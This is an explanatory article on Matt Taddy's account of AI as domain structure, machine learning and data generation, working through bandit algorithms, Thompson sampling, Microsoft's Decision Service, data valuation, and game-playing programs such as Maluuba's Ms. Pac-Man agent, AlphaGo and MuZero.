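# Matt Taddy on reinforcement learning, experimentation and data generation in AI systems

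## Taddy's argument that AI systems must generate data

Matt Taddy is a statistician and economist who taught at the University of Chicago before moving to Microsoft and then to Amazon. In *The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a chapter written for economists, he argued that an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs knowledge of the field it works in, general-purpose prediction software, and a strategy for producing new data by trying actions and recording what follows. The prediction software gets most of the publicity. Taddy calls the third element data generation, and it connects AI to a much older subject, the design of experiments. It also bears on whether a company that owns a great deal of data already has most of what it needs.

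Taddy received his doctorate in applied mathematics and statistics from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2008, and spent the next ten years at Chicago's Booth School of Business. His online CV (Taddy, 2018) also lists a research fellowship at eBay from 2014 to 2016, a post at Microsoft Research from 2016, and a year as head of economics and data science for Microsoft's business AI group. He joined Amazon as a vice president in 2018. He was chief economist for its North American consumer business and later ran its private brands, according to an Amazon Science interview, *New data-science textbook explains the ‘why’, rather than the ‘what’ of decision-making*. A staff directory, The Org's *Matt Taddy*, lists him as vice president for supply chain optimisation technology since 2023, though a third-party profile is weak evidence.

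Taddy's argument dates from the autumn of 2017. In Toronto on 13 and 14 September, the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, held its first conference on the economics of AI. The organisers wanted about thirty leading economists to set a research agenda for the next twenty years, according to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Introduction* to the resulting book. The programme for a conference in Oslo held by Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, *Big data, machine learning and the macroeconomy* (2017), lists a keynote by Taddy on "Economic AI" on the morning of 3 October. This dates the otherwise undated slides of Taddy's *Econ.AI*, which already include the three elements, written as a sum. The bureau issued the full text as a working paper, *The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in February 2018, and the University of Chicago Press published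 the book in May 2019.

### Machine learning as a component

Taddy distinguishes machine learning from AI, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data and predicts new cases, and he thinks it is basically limited to predicting a future that looks mostly like the past. An AI system, in his usage, does a whole task that only people could do before. It splits the task into many simple prediction problems and gives each one to a machine-learning component he calls "dumb".

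One of Taddy's examples is answering customers' questions about a faulty computer. An earlier generation of engineers wrote the answers by hand, as a tree of rules specifying what to reply to each thing a customer might say. The tree had to cover every case in advance, and it never did. A modern firm can use machine learning to fit a model to its existing support logs and reproduce the way its human agents have replied. Taddy suggests that to get a system that can deal with customers in general, engineers might first map out what customers want and intend, and then give each kind of intention its own routine for producing dialogue.

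The map of intentions is an example of what Taddy calls domain structure, the rules or theory of a field that make it possible to break a hard problem into easy ones. A game's rulebook provides this structure, but in a business somebody has to work out a theory of the game being played. Taddy expects that theory to come from economics for many commercial problems. The second element is general-purpose machine learning, by which he mainly means deep neural networks, models built from many layers of simple functions, along with the techniques and hardware for fitting them to very large datasets.

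For the third element, Taddy chose the word "generation" over "collection" to stress an active strategy that keeps new and useful information flowing into the components. The Oslo slides list reinforcement learning, simulation, and networks of sensors as sources. Sensors fit the definition loosely, since a camera above a shop shelf, for example, records whatever happens in front of it without trying anything out.

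Agrawal and colleagues, the book's editors, model recent AI as a drop in the cost of prediction. They expect cheaper prediction to replace human prediction and complement human judgement, meaning the knowledge of what each outcome is worth. They define prediction as using information one has to produce information one lacks, so on their account the system starts with existing data, whereas Taddy counts getting the data as part of the system.

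### Why an archive is not enough

Taddy distinguishes fixed data assets from generated data. A fixed data asset is a set of existing records of a given size, such as a company's support logs or a collection of games people have played. Generated data are the results of the system's own actions.

A new system first needs the fixed asset of existing data. Dialogue software, for example, must handle the general language of its field before it can handle a particular user's problem, and it can learn that language from old conversations. Taddy thinks that firms with large banks of human interaction, such as search engines and social networks, have a large technological advantage in building conversational systems. But the archive provides only what he calls a "warm start". Learning specific to the setting begins once the system acts on real events and records the outcomes. The system has to keep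 acting because it sets policy in a world that is uncertain and keeps changing. Taddy ends the technical part of the chapter by observing that without constant experimentation "it is not possible to learn and improve".

The chapter does not explain why a bigger archive would not be enough, but an example can show the reason. Suppose a support desk has always told customers with a frozen laptop to restart it. Its logs then hold thousands of restarts and their outcomes, but no case in which an agent suggested updating a driver first. A model fitted to these logs may predict very well how a restart will turn out. Ten times as many logs would refine that estimate without showing how well the driver update works. To find out, agents have to suggest the update to some customers. Machine-learning models are usually checked on records held back from the fitting, but that check would not reveal the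 gap, since the held-back records come from the same desk, where agents never suggested the update.

Taken literally, Taddy's closing claim is still too strong, because economists learn a good deal from records of events that nobody set up as an experiment. They either adjust for other differences between the cases or find some accident that led similar people to be treated differently. Taddy teaches these methods himself. He told Amazon Science that *Modern Business Analytics*, his later textbook with Leslie Hendrix and Matthew Harding, has one chapter on randomised and near-randomised trials and another on finding causes in purely observational data. Such methods work only if past decisions differed for reasons the analyst can either measure or treat as chance. This supports a narrower claim, that a system can learn about an action only if someone has taken it, and that deliberate experiment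 is the surest way to make that happen. How much experiments add to good existing records in a given business is an empirical question, and the chapter offers no measurement of it.

Taddy still held this position in 2022, when he made his latest traceable statement on it at a conference for Amazon's business customers. FreightWaves reported the talk in *Amazon VP explains how to move past limits of machine learning* (2022). He told the audience that looking back at old data rarely helps with decisions about the future, and mentioned that Amazon varies many of its prices at random to see how customers respond. He advised firms to feed what they learn back into production, so that data and decisions form a loop.

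Experiments on customers cost money. In Taddy's account, systems that play games improved quickly partly because "nobody loses money or gets hurt" when they try things out. Simulated data might reduce the expense and risk of experiments in other fields. His example is the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one fabricates data and the other tries to distinguish it from real data. In building software that captions photographs, one network writes captions and the other guesses whether a person or a machine wrote each one. If this works well enough, developers can train the captioner while showing far fewer foolish captions to human judges.

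Taddy presents this simulation as a complement to real experiments, and it is hard to see how it could replace them. A game program simulates its game perfectly because the rules define the game completely. A network trained on past customers, however, only reproduces the patterns in their records. Its prediction of how customers would respond to an offer that has never been made comes from those patterns or from the modeller's assumptions. Such simulation gets more use out of a fixed data asset and spares people some early mistakes, but it does not test the untried advice about the driver.

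### What Taddy means by reinforcement learning

Taddy uses the term "reinforcement learning" for the whole area of active data collection, in which machine-learning algorithms choose the data they consume. He acknowledges that he is stretching the term, which other writers sometimes reserve for specific algorithms.

Reinforcement learning in the standard sense deals with sequences of decisions. A system takes an action, receives a reward, and ends up in a new situation that depends partly on what it did. For example, a shop that orders too little stock today has empty shelves and worse choices tomorrow. The system therefore has to weigh the immediate reward against the situation an action leaves it in, and work out which of many earlier actions led to a reward. Choosing a headline for each visitor to a website is usually simpler, because the next visitor arrives regardless of what the last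 one saw. Taddy counts both problems as reinforcement learning, although only the shop's fits the standard definition.

Taddy points out that the idea is old in statistics, where parts of it were called sequential design of experiments, active learning and Bayesian optimisation. In a sequential design, the experimenter looks at the results so far before choosing the next trial. Bayesian optimisation applies this to an unknown function r(x) that takes a lot of resources to evaluate, to find the input x that gives the highest value. Taddy had worked on such methods himself, and the chapter cites a 2009 paper on optimisation that he published with Herbert Lee, Genetha Gray and Joshua Griffin.

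The method fits a flexible statistical model to the trials made so far. For every candidate x the model yields a range of plausible values of r(x) along with their probabilities. Write r_max for the best value found to date. The next trial goes to the candidate with the largest expected improvement:

E[ max(0, r(x) − r_max) ]

Expected improvement is the average amount by which x would beat the current best, counting every shortfall as zero. If the best value so far is 10, a candidate that will almost certainly return 9 has an expected improvement of almost zero. Another candidate is equally likely to return 4 or 12. Its average is only 8, but its expected improvement is half of 2, or 1, so the method tries it next. Uncertainty counts in a candidate's favour because a bad result uses up one trial, while a good result can be used from then on.

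### Policy, reward and regret

Taddy puts all of this into one general form. An event arrives, the system responds by a rule, something happens, and a number records how good the outcome was. The aim is to learn the best rule without losing too much on the way, and the loss has a name, regret:

regret = Σ [ r(d(xₜ; Ω*), yₜ) − r(d(xₜ; Ωₜ), yₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T

The symbols stand for the following.

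- t numbers the events, for instance visitors arriving at a website, and T is how many there are before learning is complete.
- xₜ is what the system can observe about event t, such as the time of day.
- d(x; Ω) is the policy, the rule that turns an observation into an action.
- Ω is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy. Ωₜ is their setting at event t, and Ω* is the setting that earns the most reward.
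- yₜ is the response, for instance whether the visitor signs up.
- r is the reward, a number calculated from the action and the response.

Each term is the reward that the best policy would have earned at one event, minus the reward that the system earned there. Imagine a shop with two versions of its sign-up page. Five visitors in a hundred sign up on the first and four in a hundred on the second, but the shop does not know this. It shows each version to a thousand people and loses about ten sign-ups by doing so. If it then keeps to the better page, its regret stays at about ten. A shop that skipped the test and settled on the worse page after a lucky run among the first few visitors would keep losing one sign-up per hundred visitors. Too much testing also loses sign-ups, and algorithms differ in how they balance these two risks.

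The same yₜ appears in both halves of the formula, which causes no problem when the response does not depend on the action, as when a system forecasts the weather. But a visitor who saw one sign-up page never responded to the other, so yₜ must represent the responses the visitor would have given to each page, only one of which the shop observes. A working system therefore cannot calculate its own regret. Statisticians use regret to compare ways of learning in proofs and simulations, where they know the right answer.

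Ω* is also only the best setting of the policy that the designers chose to build. If neither sign-up page is any good, regret can fall to zero while the shop still does badly. The sum also runs both policies over the same series of events, so it leaves out the different situations that better actions would have led to. That is fine for the website, but it misses much of what matters in the shop with the empty shelves.

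There is also some tension between the formula and Taddy's call for constant experiment. He describes learning that converges on a single Ω* after a manageable number of events, at which point there is nothing left to test. Constant experiment is needed only if the best policy keeps changing because tastes, competitors or products do. Taddy's remark about a dynamic world suggests he has this in mind, but a fixed Ω* does not account for it.

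The results also depend on the choice of r. The Oslo slides list linking long-term rewards to short-term signals as an open task, since a firm cares about keeping customers for years but its system receives clicks today. According to FreightWaves, Taddy gave the 2022 audience return rates as an example of a misleading measure. Clothes and expensive goods have the highest return rates, so a firm that aimed only to reduce returns would stop selling them. Amazon replaced the raw rate with a measure that compares each item's returns with the number expected for that kind of item.

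## Choosing which advertisement to show

The simplest case Taddy works through is a website with J advertisements and room for one banner. The site shows each visitor one advertisement, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Each advertisement j has a click rate θⱼ, the probability that a visitor who sees it will click. The rates are unknown at the start, and each visit provides information only about the advertisement shown. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, by analogy with a casino whose slot machines pay out at different rates.

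A purely exploitative site, which programmers call "greedy", always shows the advertisement with the highest click rate so far. Taddy points out that it will settle on whichever advertisement gets the first click. All the others still have a click rate of zero at that point, and later views without a click can lower the first one's rate but never bring it back to zero, so the site never shows the others again.

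This depends on scoring untried advertisements at zero. A site that initially assumed every advertisement was good would try each for a while, but it could still settle on a worse one. Suppose visitors click on one advertisement 5% of the time and on another 3% of the time. The better one has about a one in eight chance of getting no clicks in 40 views. The site may then estimate its rate at below 3%, and as long as the estimate for the other stays near 3%, the greedy site won't show the better advertisement often enough to correct the mistake.

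A purely exploratory site always picks an advertisement at random. Its estimates of both click rates keep improving, but it never uses them. With these two advertisements, it gets one fewer click per hundred visitors than it would by always showing the better one, so its regret keeps growing with its traffic.

### Thompson sampling

Taddy's main example of a compromise is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The site shows each advertisement with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far:

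P(show j next) = P(θⱼ is the largest of θ₁, …, θ_J | clicks and views so far)

To use this rule the site needs a probability distribution for each click rate. Taddy starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After some views, Bayes's rule turns the uniform prior into a Beta distribution:

θⱼ ~ Beta(1 + clicks on j, 1 + views of j without a click)

The mean of this distribution is (1 + clicks) / (2 + views), and the distribution gets narrower as views accumulate. The algorithm draws one random value from each advertisement's distribution and shows the advertisement with the highest draw. Each advertisement's chance of being shown therefore equals the probability that it is the best, and the algorithm doesn't have to calculate that probability directly, which would be awkward with many advertisements.

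Suppose advertisement A has 4 clicks in 20 views and B has none in 4. Their distributions are Beta(5, 17) and Beta(1, 5), with means of about 23% and 17%. A greedy site would show A. But four failures are weak evidence, and the probability that B is really the better one is

(17 × 18 × 19 × 20 × 21) / (22 × 23 × 24 × 25 × 26) ≈ 0.31

So the next visitor sees B with a probability of about 31%. If B then gets 20 more views without a click while A's record stays the same, the probability falls to about 1.5%. The site almost stops showing B, and nobody has to decide when to end the test.

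Expected improvement, the rule from Bayesian optimisation, gives A and B about the same score when B has only its first four failures. Measured against A's estimated 23%, each scores about 3.5 percentage points, even though B is less likely to be the best.

### What one observation is worth

Taddy thinks these methods should interest economists because they "assign a dollar value to data observations". In his example, the website earns money for each click, so its rewards are already in dollars. But Thompson sampling produces probabilities of showing each advertisement and doesn't calculate the value of an observation. That value is how much more the site would earn with the observation than without it, and calculating it requires knowing what the site will do next and for how many visitors.

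This example uses unrealistically high click rates to keep the arithmetic easy. A click pays $1. The site knows that visitors click on A 55% of the time, and it has a uniform prior for B's click rate. It can show B to one visitor, and then it must commit to A or B for the next 1,000. Without the trial, it would choose A and expect $550. With the trial, there is an even chance of a click, which would raise B's estimated rate to two thirds. The site would then choose B and expect about $667. If the visitor doesn't click, the site stays with A and still expects $550. The average of the two outcomes is about $608, so the result of the trial is worth about $58. The trial has an expected cost of 5 cents, because B's expected click rate is 50% and A's is 55%.

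| A's click rate | Visitors after the trial | Trials of B | Value of the results | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,000 | 1 | $58 | 5 cents |
| 55% | 10 | 1 | 58 cents | 5 cents |
| 70% | 1,000 | 1 | nothing | 20 cents |
| 70% | 1,000 | 2 | $17 | 40 cents |

If A's rate is 70%, a click in a single trial of B raises B's estimated rate only to 67%. The site would show A whatever the result, so one trial is worth nothing. Two clicks in two trials would raise the estimate to 75% and the site would switch to B, so the two trials together are worth about $17. This supports Taddy's point that the value of data "is only defined in a specific context". It also means that no fixed price per observation could be right, even on one website.

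### Headlines on MSN

Taddy mentions that Microsoft's news site, MSN.com, used the same approach to choose headlines instead of advertisements. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, called the Decision Service. It dealt with a contextual bandit problem, in which the site has some information about each visitor and learns which headlines suit which people. For logged-in visitors, it had details such as age, location and the topics they had clicked on before. It chose the top story from the articles editors had selected, typically some tens of them, and its reward was a click.

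On MSN, the Decision Service chose an article at random a third of the time and otherwise showed the one its current model rated highest, rather than using Thompson sampling. It waited ten minutes for a click before recording a failure, and it deployed a new model every five minutes.

The system also recorded the probability with which it had chosen each article. Analysts could then estimate how a different policy π would have performed without ever running it:

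estimated reward of π = (1/N) Σ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} × rₜ / pₜ

Here xₜ is what the site knew about visitor t, aₜ is the article it showed, pₜ is the recorded probability of showing that article, and rₜ is the reward. The term 1{…} equals 1 if π would have chosen the same article and 0 if not. If the system showed an article with a probability of one in fifty, a click on it counts fifty times, to account for similar visits on which the system showed something else. The formula can't be used to evaluate an action whose probability was zero, such as the driver update that the support desk never suggested.

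The same records can test many policies, so Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion policies takes no more data than 21 ordinary A/B tests, which randomly split visitors between two versions. An observation can therefore be valuable beyond the one decision it was collected for. But the records have to be accurate. When the team simulated editors overriding a tenth of the choices without updating the logged probabilities, its performance estimates were off by a factor of three.

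Before adopting the system, MSN ran an A/B test against the editors' ordering, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. On one segment of the home page, the Slate, the proportion of views that led to a click rose by more than 25% over two weeks. On the Panel, which had ten times the traffic, it rose by 5.3%. Visits per user and the length of visits held steady or improved, so the extra clicks apparently didn't reduce readers' longer-term interest. In early 2016 MSN made the system the default for all logged-in users.

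Microsoft publicised a gain of 26%. Agarwal and Langford wrote in a blog post that clicks on MSN.com had increased by that much, and Microsoft's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the same figure as the average gain. Weighting the two tested segments by their traffic gives a gain closer to 7%. MSN later used the system elsewhere, which may explain some of the difference.

TrackRevenue's use of the Decision Service is closer to Taddy's advertising example. The company used it to choose landing pages for advertisements inside apps, with revenue as the reward. The Decision Service earned 18% more than the company's existing bandit algorithm, which ignored context. The two methods were otherwise similar, so the difference is a fair measure of what context added. In 2018, a two-week deployment for advertising on the Xbox home screen produced 60% more clicks than choosing at random,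 which is a weaker baseline. All these results come from the company that built the system.

Microsoft also turned the research project into a hosted service called Personalizer, which it sold to other firms so they could run a contextual bandit without building one. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions*, the service needed a few thousand rewards before it ranked options effectively. A busy news site gets that many in minutes, but a shop with 50 visitors a day would need months, and by then its stock might have changed.

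Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer set-ups on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. It gave no reason in its notice. When it retired a related product, Intelligent Recommendations, in March 2026, it cited a change of strategy "with the onset of the copilot era". Personalizer's closure suggests that selling bandits as a general service wasn't a priority, but it is poor evidence that they had stopped working.

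### Data as labour

Taddy suggests that research on data markets should look at how working AI systems value data, and he mentions the proposal to treat data as labour. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that technology companies treat users' data as capital the companies created by watching people, which ignores the users' part in producing it and weakens their incentive to produce good data. Lanier and Weyl, who co-wrote the paper, hope that paying people for data might provide income and a sense of purpose if many traditional jobs disappear.

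In the advertising example, paying each visitor the value of their own observation would leave most with next to nothing, even if their data together were worth a lot. The first visitor to see B supplies information worth $58, but any other visitor could have supplied it, so none of them can demand $58. Once the site has settled on an advertisement, one more click on it changes no decision and is worth almost nothing. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think the problem is that people who supply data lack bargaining power, and they look to competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" to provide it.

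The market that has since developed is mainly for AI training data, and it rarely pays the people who made the data. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) examined 73 publicly disclosed deals and found six that mentioned sharing revenue with the data's creators. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) found seven such deals among 24 major ones. Both samples leave out whatever companies keep private.

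Many of the large deals set a fixed fee for access to an archive. OpenAI, for example, agreed to pay News Corp roughly $250 million over five years. A fixed fee doesn't change with how valuable the data is in each use. Jia and colleagues propose testing samples of a dataset on small models and using the results to estimate how much the whole dataset would improve performance on a particular task. This is similar to the calculation for B and has the same limitation, since the estimate holds only for that task and for a buyer who already has the same data.

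Some buyers now pay for new data instead. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe companies such as Mercor, which pays experts by the hour to produce material that AI developers ask for. Mercor's revenue is running at $450 million a year. This is much closer to ordinary labour, because the expert does specific work that a random visitor couldn't do.

### Whether more data keeps helping

If an observation is valuable only when it changes a decision, further observations of the same kind should be worth less and less. Research on Amazon's sales forecasts partly supports this. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of a longer sales history from that of a larger number of products. In theory both should reduce forecast errors, with diminishing returns, but they found that a longer history helped while adding products made essentially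 no difference.

Search engines provide a more direct test, because they learn from what users click on. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) persuaded Cliqz, a small German search engine, to keep its algorithm fixed and vary only the amount of user data it used. People then rated the quality of the results without knowing where they came from. More data hardly improved the results for popular queries but substantially improved those for rare ones, which made up 74% of the traffic. A rare query is like advertisement B after four views, when a few more observations can still change the choice.

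The gain from more data looks small for a larger firm. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate how results for new queries improve as data accumulate. The improvement was logarithmic, with each doubling of the data adding about the same amount. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions. The small gain is compatible with the Cliqz experiment, since Bing already had far more data than Cliqz.

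These findings put some limits on the advantage Taddy sees in large data banks. In search, the advantage seems greatest over very small rivals and for unusual requests, but none of the studies examined the conversational systems he had in mind.

The studies also deal mainly with the quantity of data, but its age mattered a great deal on MSN. When Agarwal and colleagues replayed a day of MSN's records, a newly trained policy overtook the editors' ordering after about 65,000 interactions, roughly a minute of traffic at a thousand requests a second. They also trained a policy on one day's data and left it unchanged, and it achieved 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on the same day's data on the second day and only 46% on the third. The comparison favours the fresh policies because they were tested on the day they had learned from. News also goes out of date unusually fast. Amazon's forecasts,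 by contrast, kept improving as a product's sales history grew longer.

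## Learning to play Ms. Pac-Man and Go

A move in a game, unlike the choice of a headline, changes the position from which the player moves next, so game-playing programs do reinforcement learning in the standard sense. They can also gather data much faster than a website, because they don't have to wait for visitors. Taddy's main example is the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player steers the title character round a maze. She earns points by eating pellets and fruit, and loses a life if one of four ghosts touches her. Power pellets briefly turn the ghosts blue, and while they are blue she can eat them for extra points.

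Maluuba, a company owned by Microsoft, built a program that learned to play Ms. Pac-Man well. Its design depends on splitting up the reward, as van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) describe in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*.

### One value function for each location

Many programs of this kind use a single deep neural network to estimate a value function, meaning the future reward to expect after each possible move. In Ms. Pac-Man, that reward depends on the positions of over 150 objects, which allow about 10⁷⁷ possible situations. The Maluuba team instead gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward and estimated the future reward from each one separately.

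To do this, the program learns one value function for each location in the maze. The function estimates how readily Ms. Pac-Man would reach that location after each possible move, on a scale from 0 to 1, with earlier arrivals scoring higher. The team found that the estimates ranked the moves well even though they assume, incorrectly, that she moves at random after the first move. Each function depends only on her position and direction, so it covers about a thousand situations and fits in an ordinary table.

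To choose a move, the program takes the value function for the location of each object on the screen, multiplies it by the object's worth, and adds up the results:

score of move a = Σ wᵢ × v(location of i, a), summed over all objects i

The worth wᵢ is 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for an ordinary ghost. When a ghost moves, the program switches to the value function for the ghost's new location and doesn't need to learn anything new.

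Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction and can go left or right. The values in this example are invented.

| Object | Worth | Value, left | Value, right | Score, left | Score, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet, close by on the left | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 9 | 3 |
| Power pellet, further off on the right | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 10 |
| Ghost, some way off on the left | −1,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −50 | −10 |
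| Total | | | | −36 | 3 |

The program goes right. Without the ghost, left would have won by 14 to 13.

These weights could keep the program from finishing a level. If only the pellet on the left remains, moving left scores −41 and moving right scores −7, so the program avoids the last pellet. In training, game scores rose to about 10,000 and then fell, because the better the program became at predicting ghosts, the more it avoided them. The team solved this by rescaling the scores from edible objects to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost's weight to −10. The pellet then adds 1 to the left move and the ghost subtracts 0.5, so the program goes left. The published game scores come from this version.

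### What the program learned from its own games

The program starts without any value functions and adds one for each new location it reaches as it explores, ending up with close to 1,800 across the game's four mazes. All the functions can learn from the same moves, whatever those moves were meant to achieve, so the program uses each observation efficiently. The team trained it on about 150 million frames of play, compared with 800 million for A3C, a standard method that uses one network for the whole game.

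| Player | Fixed start | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Maluuba's program | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given the objects' positions | 2,423 | 589 |

For the random starts, the team started each program partway through a game that a person had played. A3C did about as well with raw pixels as with the objects' positions, so the Maluuba program's advantage doesn't seem to come from having easier inputs. A simpler test, in which the player collects fruit on a ten-by-ten grid, also suggests that the advantage comes from dividing the problem. Limiting each value function to the inputs relevant to it improved the divided program, but the same network layout made a program with a single value function worse.

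The Ms. Pac-Man results also support Taddy's case for experimentation. The team tried several combinations of settings, and all passed 10,000 points in training except the one without exploration, which did very badly and kept repeating the same poor route, much as a greedy website keeps showing the first advertisement that gets a click. The successful versions added random numbers to the scores of the first 50 moves of each game, or a bonus for moves the program had rarely tried from its current position, or both. The team rejected the simpler method of sometimes moving at random, which resembles what MSN did with headlines, because a random move at the wrong moment could send Ms. Pac-Man into a ghost.

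### Taddy's account of the program

Taddy describes the system as 163 machine-learning tasks, with a deep neural network for each cell of the board and others to track the characters. But van Seijen and colleagues stored their nearly 1,800 value functions as tables, and they argue that deep networks would do more harm than good on problems this small. Taddy may have been counting the objects with separate rewards, which would give a number close to 163. The example still supports his point about dividing a hard problem into easy ones, but not his emphasis on deep networks, because the program used tables and did better than several deep networks.

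Taddy also credits the system with the highest possible score. It reached 999,990, just below the million at which the counter returns to zero, but only in a separate experiment. For that experiment, the team added a component that recorded every sequence of moves that had completed a level without losing a life, and replayed it when the same level came up again. This works only because the game always starts in the same way, and the team presented it as exploiting a weakness of the fixed-start test. The scores of about 25,000 are better evidence of learning.

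Taddy suggests, as a hypothetical example of a warm start, that such a system could begin with records of how people have played. Maluuba's program learned entirely from its own games, so it relied more on data it generated itself than his description implies.

### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every continuation. Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that learned from both human games and self-play, in which a system produces training data by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three main stages of training.

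The team first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network correctly predicted 57% of moves in games outside its training data. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose the moves it had played in games it won. The copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

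For the third stage, the team needed a value network to predict the winner from any position. When they trained it on the human games, it memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so millions of positions contain much less independent information than millions of separate games would. The team then generated 30 million new games by self-play and took one position from each. After training on these positions, the network's error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. The two tests used different games, so the narrowing of the gap matters more than the error levels. Taddy's chapter has no such direct measurement of how generated data can make up for a weakness in an archive.

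When choosing a move, AlphaGo simulates many continuations. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of the simulations that have taken move a from position s, P is the probability the policy network gives that move, and N is the number of times the simulations have tried it. The bonus u shrinks with each try, so the search explores promising moves before concentrating on the best. To judge the positions it reaches, AlphaGo uses both the value network and a quick playout of the rest of the game with a simpler move predictor.

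The policy network trained on human games guided the search better than its stronger self-play copy, presumably because people consider a variety of good moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on one. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

### One network and no human games

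DeepMind then removed the human games altogether. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that human knowledge may be too expensive, unreliable or simply unavailable for some problems. The resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, starts with random moves and uses a single network, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each position, the network produces a set of move probabilities p and a prediction v of the result. A search guided by the network then produces better move probabilities, π. The program plays the game to its end and records the result z as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

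(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term brings the predicted result closer to the real one, and the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search. The third, weighted by a constant c, keeps the parameters small so that the network doesn't just memorise its games. A better network improves the search, which then produces better games for the next round of training.

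The program trained without human games, but it still needed deliberate exploration. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it chose each move with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it, rather than always playing the most-visited move. The team also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any legal move.

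After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. The second match is the better test of whether human data helps, because Master used the same learning method but began with human games and had some hand-built features. The team also trained the same kind of network only to imitate human games. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught player, but was losing to it within a day.

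AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero don't fit Taddy's picture of ever more components. He writes that AlphaGo divided Go into "an even larger number" of machine-learning problems than the Ms. Pac-Man system did, but AlphaGo's developers trained three deep networks and a fast move predictor. AlphaGo Zero has one network, which performs two tasks if one counts predicting moves and predicting results separately. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, a gap that gives the stronger player about a 97% chance of winning.

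AlphaGo Zero fits the rest of Taddy's framework better, and he mentions it as an example of a system that can start without existing data in a narrow, highly structured setting. Its developers supplied the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The rules mattered because they let the program simulate games and determine who had won. The developers didn't use this knowledge to divide Go into many small problems, as Maluuba had done with Ms. Pac-Man.

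### Whether people must supply the structure

Taddy concludes from these systems that AI companies choose games because the rules are explicit, while a business has to work out its own rules. He expects machine learning to become a cheap commodity, but not the knowledge needed to combine its components. The people who succeed in business AI should therefore be those who can break their field's problems into pieces that machine learning can solve.

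The computer scientist Rich Sutton draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but later holds it back, and that general methods win because they can use ever more computing power. Researchers spent years trying to exploit the special features of chess and Go before large-scale search and learning overtook their methods. He describes similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, a more general system should eventually make Maluuba's hand-designed division unnecessary.

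MuZero, a later DeepMind program, is evidence for Sutton's view. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. They didn't give it the rules of the games. MuZero turns the board or screen into a set of numbers and learns to predict how each move would change them, what reward would follow, which moves are good and how the game will turn out. It then searches using these predictions, whereas AlphaGo Zero searched using the real rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

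MuZero also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, including Ms. Pac-Man. On a scale where a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041% after 20 billion frames of play per game. A version designed to need less data reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, not far above the 150 million that Maluuba used. These medians cover all 57 games, so they can't be compared directly with Maluuba's scores, but they show that a general method can play many different video games very well without anyone dividing each game into parts.

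But MuZero still needed software that applied the rules and returned the result of every move. It could do without an explanation of the game because it could play so often. A shop has no perfect copy of its customers and can't run 20 billion trials with real ones. MuZero's method also treats the result of each move as fixed and doesn't directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker. A shop faces both chance and hidden information. Its managers' knowledge may therefore be very valuable simply because it reduces the number of experiments needed.

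### Language models and checkable tasks

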